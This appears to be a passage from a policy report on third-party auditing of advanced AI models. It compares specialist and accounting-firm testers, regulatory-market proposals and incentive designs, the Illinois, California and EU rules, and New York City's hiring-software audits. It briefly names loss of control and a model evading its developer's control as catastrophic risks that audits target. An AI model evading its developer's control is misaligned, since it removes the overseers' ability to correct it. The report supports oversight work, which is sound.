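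A more basic limit is that the study describes how governments and private firms share the work but does not measure which arrangement prevents more accidents. An industry may have public auditors because of an old scandal or a powerful agency, so copying its arrangement would not necessarily make AI safer.

The division of work between public bodies and private auditors can also change. In several of the industries, including aviation and medical products, public bodies first learned about the risks through their own access to companies, then wrote clearer rules and gradually left more of the auditing to private firms. If AI followed the same course, governments would do the early testing, and a large private market would develop only after they had worked out what makes a good test.

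### Specialists, accounting firms or governments?

Small specialist firms are best suited to run the hardest tests today, because they invented many of the methods and can change them quickly. Stein and colleagues advise testers to focus on one or two subjects, which should help the field mature. But specialisation leaves a small firm dependent on a few developers, and the firm may struggle if two of its best researchers leave.

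Large accounting and consulting firms have strengths that specialists lack, including thousands of other clients, established rules on conflicts of interest and enough money to survive losing a developer as a client. They also have well-known names, which matter when buyers cannot judge quality. Members of the public in DSIT's focus groups said they relied on shortcuts such as familiar brands and quality marks. Such shortcuts could help a large firm win work even if a specialist's tests were better.

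A $64 million market would be too small on its own to interest most global firms. They are more likely to enter through the much larger business of advising companies that deploy AI, which creates a conflict of interest because a firm could end up testing safeguards it designed. The DRCF found that many assurance providers offer to help fix the weaknesses they discover, and that larger providers generally take an active part in the fixes.

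Governments can examine classified dangers, and developers cannot replace them with a more lenient tester. But governments usually pay less than AI companies and struggle to expand quickly. Brundage and colleagues want the body that oversees auditors to be a nonprofit with government authority, so that it can offer higher salaries than a government department.

The three kinds of tester could also work together. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a large firm could lead an audit and hire specialists for the technical parts, much as Accenture can through Faculty. The lead firm would take responsibility for the whole report, but it might sign conclusions it does not understand, while the specialists who do understand them have no say over the final wording. Requiring the lead auditor to sign the report personally would give that person a reason to ask harder questions, and this practice has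 improved results in financial auditing.

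## Do legal audit requirements produce a working market?

A law that requires developers to buy outside audits would give testing firms the steady demand they lack. But a developer forced to buy an audit it doesn't want will look for a cheap and easy one. Illinois passed such a law for advanced AI models in 2026, and its first audits are due in 2028. Until then, the closest evidence comes from New York City's law on hiring software and the European Union's rules for large online platforms, two older laws that made companies arrange audits of their own technology.

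### Regulatory markets

In 2019 Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed a "regulatory market" for AI. They developed the idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), after Clark had co-founded Anthropic. Under their proposal, the government would license private regulators and set the outcomes AI companies must achieve. Every developer would have to buy regulation from a licensed regulator, which would work out the detailed rules and tests. The government could withdraw a regulator's licence if its clients fell short of the required outcomes.

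Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack the speed and technical knowledge to write good detailed rules for AI, and that competition would give private regulators a reason to invent better ones. For example, a government might limit self-driving cars to one serious accident per 10 million miles. One private regulator might inspect each company's software line by line, while another monitors the cars on the road. If both achieve the required safety and the second costs less, it will win more clients.

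But the government has to be able to observe the outcomes. A million cars that each drive 10,000 miles a year would have about 1,000 serious accidents at the permitted rate, so a regulator whose clients had twice as many would stand out within months. Catastrophes are too rare to expose a bad regulator this quickly. If a private regulator let its clients run a 1% chance of disaster each year when the limit was 0.1%, there would still be a 90% chance that nothing had gone wrong after ten years. The government would have to judge the regulator by its methods, which are as hard to assess as any other safety test.

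### Rewarding testers for vigilance

*Both Eyes Open* (2023), an earlier paper by Bova, Di Stefano and Han, examines how a government should reward the private regulators in such a market. It uses evolutionary game theory, in which developers and regulators gradually copy whichever strategies earn the most. Under a "bounty incentive", the government rewards a regulator only for catching an unsafe developer. Under a "vigilant incentive", it rewards all regulators except those it finds to have missed unsafe conduct they should have detected.

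Bounties may not be the better way to encourage hard work, because developers can learn how much effort each regulator makes and adjust their behaviour to it. Suppose a developer gains $10 million by skipping safety work and loses $20 million if a tester catches it. A careful tester catches 80% of unsafe developers, so its clients would lose $16 million on average by skipping the work. That is more than they would gain, so they behave safely. A shallow tester catches only 30%, so its clients lose $6 million on average and skip the work. Careful testing costs the tester an extra $1 million, and the government's reward is $5 million.

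| Tester's average gain | Careful tester | Shallow tester |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty incentive | −$1 million | $1.5 million |
| Vigilant incentive | $4 million | $1.5 million |

Under the bounty, the careful tester never earns the reward because it deters its clients from unsafe behavior and so has no violations to find. The shallow tester earns the reward 30% of the time. Under the vigilant incentive, the careful tester always collects its $5 million, while the shallow tester loses the money whenever it misses an unsafe client.

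The second row assumes that the government eventually discovers every miss. If it discovered only one in five, the shallow tester would keep $4.3 million on average, more than the careful one. In this example, careful testing is more profitable only if the government discovers more than about 29% of misses.

The way the government rewards testers makes the most difference when getting caught would cost a developer between $10 million and about $33 million. At $10 million, even the careful tester's clients would skip the safety work, while above about $33 million, a shallow tester would be enough to deter developers from skipping it.

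Bova and his co-authors warn that a government can easily choose incentives that defeat the purpose of a regulatory market. None of the laws described below includes a vigilant incentive. Under each, the audited company pays for the audit, or at least arranges it, and no public body rewards the auditor for careful work. A government could get a similar effect by fining testers for failures they should have found, but it would still have to find out what they missed.

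### Audit rules compared

The table compares the new American state laws on AI auditing with the two older audit laws. The EU also has a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which is less prescriptive.

| Law | Who needs an outside audit? | How often? | Who chooses and pays the auditor? | What must the auditor avoid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers of the most advanced AI models | Every year from 2028 | The developer | Payment that depends on the results; a financial interest in the developer |
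| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody | No set interval | The company, if it wants an audit | Payment that depends on the results, for state-designated testers; seeking a job with the client during an audit |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers that use certain hiring software | Within a year before use | The employer or the software's vendor | A financial interest in either company; involvement in developing the software |
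| EU Digital Services Act | Very large online platforms and search engines | At least once a year | The platform | Payment that depends on the results; related consulting work within 12 months of the audit |

All four let the auditor accept an ordinary fee from the company it examines. Banning payment for a favourable result removes the most blatant conflict of interest, but an auditor the company considers too strict can still lose next year's contract.

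### Illinois: an annual audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The state House had passed it 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes Illinois as the first US state to require third-party audits of AI models.

The audit duty applies to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from certain causes, such as expert help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful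 human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to report whether the developer has substantially complied with these duties, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The auditor must describe its methods and disclose conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign the report. The framework must cover the developer's own use of its models, so the audit can address dangers that arise before release.

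The weakness is that the developer writes the framework. Suppose one developer promises to test every model for hacking ability before its staff use it, and another promises to do so only before public release. Both could pass the audit, although the second developer's staff would be using untested models. The law also doesn't require the auditor to run its own safety tests. A framework must describe how the developer uses outside testers, but an auditor could check that description without examining a model.

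The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for its work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. To protect its secrets, the developer may require the auditor to work on the developer's premises and forbid copying documents or taking notes. These limits could leave the auditor with few records, which would make its work hard to check later.

The developer receives the report first, then has 30 days to publish a redacted version and send it to two state offices. DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the full report. The developer must keep an unredacted copy and explain its redactions where confidentiality allows, but the officials who enforce the law may not know what a redacted passage contains.

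A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later violation. Brundage and colleagues estimated that even a moderately thorough audit could cost $1 million or more, so a first penalty might be cheaper than the audit. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, $3 million is 0.015% of that revenue. The embarrassment of being sued by the state's attorney general would probably matter more than the penalty.

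The audit requirement will create regular but small demand. If eight developers each paid $1 million a year, the $8 million total would support 16 people at the $500,000 per employee assumed earlier, or half the staff of one 32-person testing firm. Some work may come sooner, since Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the deadline. Much of the audit work will involve checking documents and internal controls, which large accounting firms already know how to do, so the law may create little work for specialists in biological weapons or deceptive models.

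Illinois can also charge large developers fees, divided proportionally among them, to cover the cost of administering the law. This levy is small and does not pay for the auditors.

### California: approved testers, but no duty to hire them

SB 813 started out much closer to a regulatory market. Under the original version, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), California's attorney general would have designated private bodies for renewable three-year terms. These bodies would have certified AI models and withdrawn certificates from those that no longer met their requirements. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care, unless the victim showed otherwise.

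That presumption would have given developers a reason to pay for certification. If a developer expected lawsuits to cost it $20 million a year and certification cut that by a quarter, a certificate would be worth $5 million a year. But a certificate from a lenient certifier would have offered the same presumption as one from a strict certifier. Unless the state kept lenient certifiers out, developers would have had a strong incentive to choose the most lenient one.

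Legislators removed the presumption, and by July 2026 the bill instead proposed a state commission to write a minimum standard and an advanced one (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813*, 2026). Amendments on 24 August removed the commission too. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, welcomed those changes but still opposed the bill.

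Governor Gavin Newsom signed a pared-down version of the bill on 9 September. The law, as published in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to develop criteria and an application process for independent verification organisations (IVOs) by January 2028. IVOs are auditors that the state designates as experts in assessing AI risks. They may charge the companies they assess a reasonable market rate, but the law states that no company has to hire one.

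Lawsuits could still create some demand for audits. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit that follows a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The Business Software Alliance complains that companies may feel pressure to buy audits defensively. It has an interest in resisting such pressure, but its argument is plausible because a developer would rather tell a jury that it hired an approved auditor than explain why it didn't.

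The trade group also objects that the law sets few minimum qualifications for IVOs. The law leaves the criteria to the agency and does not require a record of similar work or independent validation of an auditor's methods. This could let weak firms claim the state's approval. But a strict rule on past experience would favour established consultants over new specialists, who may know far more about advanced models.

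Newsom signed a second law, AB 1405, on the same day (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell "covered AI audits", which assess the controls a company needs to comply with state law. A safety test that only measures a model's hacking ability would probably fall outside that definition.

To register, an auditor must describe its services and methods, but it doesn't have to pass an examination. A registered auditor may not audit a system it helped design, which addresses the conflict of selling both advice and audits. It also may not assign anyone who worked on the same matter for the client in the previous 12 months. Its reports must describe what it could not assess, and it must keep records for at least ten years, which investigators could check if a client's model later caused harm.

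Licensed accountants can meet the law's independence and reporting requirements by following their own professional rules. This avoids duplicate regulation, but it gives accounting firms an early advantage over specialist testers, which must adapt to new rules.

Neither law settles who should pay for computing power. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that the METR inquiry into the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 in credits that OpenAI provided for free. That amount is within the range Brundage and colleagues gave for the entire cost of a basic audit. A tester might accept a modest fee and still depend on the developer for computing power worth as much as a basic audit.

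Illinois and California have each created half of a regulatory market. Illinois requires developers to buy audits but does not license the auditors. California will designate expert auditors, called IVOs, but using them is voluntary. A developer could hire a California IVO for its Illinois audit, but is not required to.

California could still require developers of the most powerful systems to admit embedded evaluators. Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether it should, and whether the state should set standards for an adequate audit, Jefferson Public Radio reports. The requirement would create demand for audits, and the standards would make it harder to satisfy that demand with a shallow one.

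### Proposals in Congress

The FRONTIER Act would put testing requirements into federal law. It was still a bill in October 2026, according to Jefferson Public Radio. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, supported it, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat who co-chairs the House AI caucus, had called in September for a committee vote.

The "Great American AI Act", a bipartisan discussion draft, comes closer to Hadfield and Clark's idea. As DLA Piper describes it, the federal government would license and oversee IVOs, and large developers would have to hire them for audits. This would combine the Illinois duty with California's system of official approval, but developers would still hire their own auditors. Virginia has passed a law directing officials to study whether an IVO system would be feasible.

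Anthropic wants compulsory outside checks too. Its June 2026 framework, quoted in the California committee's analysis, proposed that developers regularly engage at least one qualified evaluator with no financial interest in them. The evaluator would receive the unredacted risk report and publish its own review, including any disagreement with the developer's main claims. In an accompanying essay, Amodei went further and called for compulsory third-party tests covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could worsen the other risks. The government would be able to block or reverse the release of a model that did not meet high safety standards.

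Amodei's proposal would do more for specialist testers than the Illinois law, because it requires tests of the models themselves. It would also give developers far more reason to seek a lenient tester, because a bad result could block a release worth hundreds of millions of dollars instead of only producing a critical report. Who selects the tester would therefore matter even more.

### The EU's code for general-purpose AI

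Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks to health, safety or society. Developers can show they comply by following a code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

Signatories to the code's safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models in addition to running their own tests. The two main exceptions are for a model that is similar to, and at least as safe as, one that has already been through the process, and for a developer that searched early but could not find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

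The second exception is understandable, because a shortage of testers could otherwise stop a developer from releasing a safe model. But it also weakens the demand that might end the shortage. Suppose only two firms can test a model's knowledge of dangerous viruses, and both are busy for three months. A developer that had to wait would pay a high price to be tested first, which would give a third firm a good reason to enter the market. That reason is much weaker if the developer can go ahead without testing by either firm.

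The code does not create a fund to pay evaluators, so the developer and the tester have to agree on terms themselves, much as they would in a voluntary test.

The EU does have a check that developers do not arrange. The Next Web reports that a scientific panel of 60 independent experts began work in June 2026. If the panel warns that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, the Commission can investigate. A third of the panel's members can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer. The panel cannot test every model, but it can advise public officials without depending on developers for contracts.

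### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. The law covers software that scores or ranks job applicants. Before using such a tool, an employer must have an independent auditor check it for bias and must publish a summary of the results.

The auditor mainly calculates how often the software selects people of each sex and ethnic group. If it selects 20% of men and 15% of women, for example, the women's "impact ratio" is 15 divided by 20, or 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low one and keep using the software, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

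For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for these audits. They found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and found the notices the law requires for job applicants from only 13.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used hiring software, and others may have decided that their tools fell outside the definition. The city's rules cover a tool only if it plays a dominant part in the decision, and employers judge that for themselves. Wright and colleagues used the term "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell an employer that has no duty to publish from one that is ignoring its duty.

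An employer with a bad result also had a good reason not to publish it. The penalty was at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, while publishing evidence of bias could lead to a discrimination lawsuit that cost far more.

*Auditing Work* (2024), by Lara Groves and colleagues, examined the auditors' side through interviews with people who worked under the law. They found that auditors struggled to get data from employers and software vendors, and that people disagreed widely about who counted as a legitimate auditor. The law had created some business, but auditors offered very different services under the same name. Groves and colleagues also blamed industry lobbying for narrowing the definition of hiring software until most companies considered their tools exempt.

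The city did little to correct this. In December 2025 New York's state comptroller reported that the department in charge had received only two complaints about hiring software in roughly two years. Applicants can hardly complain about software they don't know an employer is using. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies.

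Illinois has avoided one of these mistakes by basing its requirement on revenue and computing power, which are much harder to reinterpret than software's influence on a manager's decision. Large developers must also register with the state, and there are only a handful of them, so officials will notice a missing audit. Poor audits will be harder to spot, and New York's experience gives little guidance on that because so few employers published anything.

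### Yearly audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act has produced far more audits. It requires very large online platforms and search engines, such as Facebook, TikTok and Google Search, to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the act, which include assessing how its service might spread illegal content or harm children. The EU can fine violators up to 6% of their worldwide annual revenue. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, that is $1.2 billion, or 400 times the maximum penalty for a repeat violation in Illinois.

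The platforms published their first audit reports in late 2024. Most had hired large accounting or consulting firms. EY audited Google and Meta, KPMG audited TikTok, and the consulting company FTI audited X. Wikipedia instead used Holistic AI, a specialist firm. A compulsory audit with serious penalties can therefore create steady business within a year or two, but most of it may go to firms that already audit large companies.

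For each duty, the auditors could give a positive conclusion, a positive one with comments, or a negative one. The first reports included some negative conclusions, and the platforms then had to publish their responses to the auditors' recommendations. The negative conclusions are some evidence that an auditor can criticise a client that chose and paid it, at least when its report will be public and a regulator will read it.

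Under the EU's detailed rules, a platform gives its auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance. Critics objected that auditors relied heavily on these benchmarks. If a platform defines "timely" removal of illegal content as removal within a week, an auditor that accepts the definition may find that the platform met its duty. Illinois will face the same problem because its auditors will measure developers against frameworks that the developers wrote.

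Some auditors also declined to reach conclusions on matters the Commission was already investigating. This may have been legally prudent, but it meant readers learned least about some of the most serious suspicions. The Commission did not need the audits to identify these suspicions. It opened its first formal case under the act, against X, in December 2023, before the first audit reports came out, and fined the company €120 million two years later.

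Before the act became law, Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt warned in *Taming the Few* (2021) that a small group of powerful platforms could capture the auditors they paid. The published reports cannot show whether this has happened, because a negative conclusion shows only that an auditor was willing to criticise its client on that point, not what it left out. To measure leniency, the Commission would need to order second audits of the same duties, as the researchers in Gujarat did with pollution readings.

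### Would licensed testers compete on leniency?

Andrew Freedman, one of the main advocates of IVOs, leads Fathom, the AI governance nonprofit that sponsored SB 813. In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Keller Scholl, an independent policy analyst, describes Freedman's proposal and argues against it. Under the proposal, the government would set safety standards and license the testers, and developers that chose to take part would get some protection from lawsuits. Freedman believes this would "insulate the facts" about AI systems from political decisions on what to do about them.

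There is a good argument for separating those jobs. It takes technical expertise to find out whether a model can help someone break into a power station, but how much of that risk the public should accept is a political question. Officials who have promised to promote the AI industry may not want to hear the technical findings, and a tester outside government is freer to report them. Scholl replies that evidence alone does not protect a subject from politics, pointing out that people still fight over vaccines even though they are safe.

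Scholl's main objection is that licensed testers would have to meet the government's minimum standard but would otherwise compete for developers' business by being quick and cheap. He compares them with the credit rating agencies before 2008, which were lenient despite their official recognition. He also doubts that punishment would come soon enough or cost enough to change a tester's behaviour. The accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed, paid a fine of only $745,000.

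Scholl adds that customers may not correct the problem. Someone who buys a building wants a strict fire inspection because a fire would destroy their property. But much of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on people other than those who buy access to the model, so these customers may prefer a developer that spends its time on new features.

New York's experience supports part of this argument. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations are more likely to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only to satisfy the law. Many New York employers seem to have done even less than that. But they mostly didn't publish audits, which is a different problem from choosing a lenient auditor. They had little need to look for one because the law set no pass mark and its penalties were tiny.

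The platform audits fit Scholl's prediction less well. EY, KPMG and the others had a strong commercial incentive to please some of the world's richest companies, yet their first reports contained negative conclusions. Fear of the Commission, which could compare a report with its own findings, probably contributed. But the auditors also relied on their clients' benchmarks, a kind of leniency that competition would encourage, because a firm that insisted on stricter ones would be more expensive and less attractive to clients.

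Neither law is a full test of Freedman's proposal. New York did not license its auditors, and the EU did not create a special licence that platform auditors could lose. Neither offered protection from lawsuits in return for an audit. California had the best chance to try the idea, but its legislature removed that protection before passing SB 813. Freedman can fairly say that nobody has tried his system, but that leaves him with no record of success to set against the failures Scholl describes.

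Random assignment would stop developers from choosing lenient testers, but Scholl argues that it would also destroy the competition that is supposed to improve testing. If every licensed tester gets the same share of the work, none gains by inventing a better test.

That seems too pessimistic. Under the pooled fund that Kalkar and colleagues designed, a tester with a better method could win more work without having to please the developer. The committee choosing among testers might judge badly, and it would need expert members whom the industry did not control. But testers would be competing for the approval of an informed buyer rather than the company they were examining.

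The threat of losing a licence is weaker than Freedman's case requires. If four firms do all the testing and the government closes one, it removes a quarter of the supply while developers are still waiting for tests. Scholl points out that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few remain. The regulator therefore needs smaller punishments that it is willing to use, such as fines, temporary bans on taking new clients, or bans on the individuals who signed a careless report.
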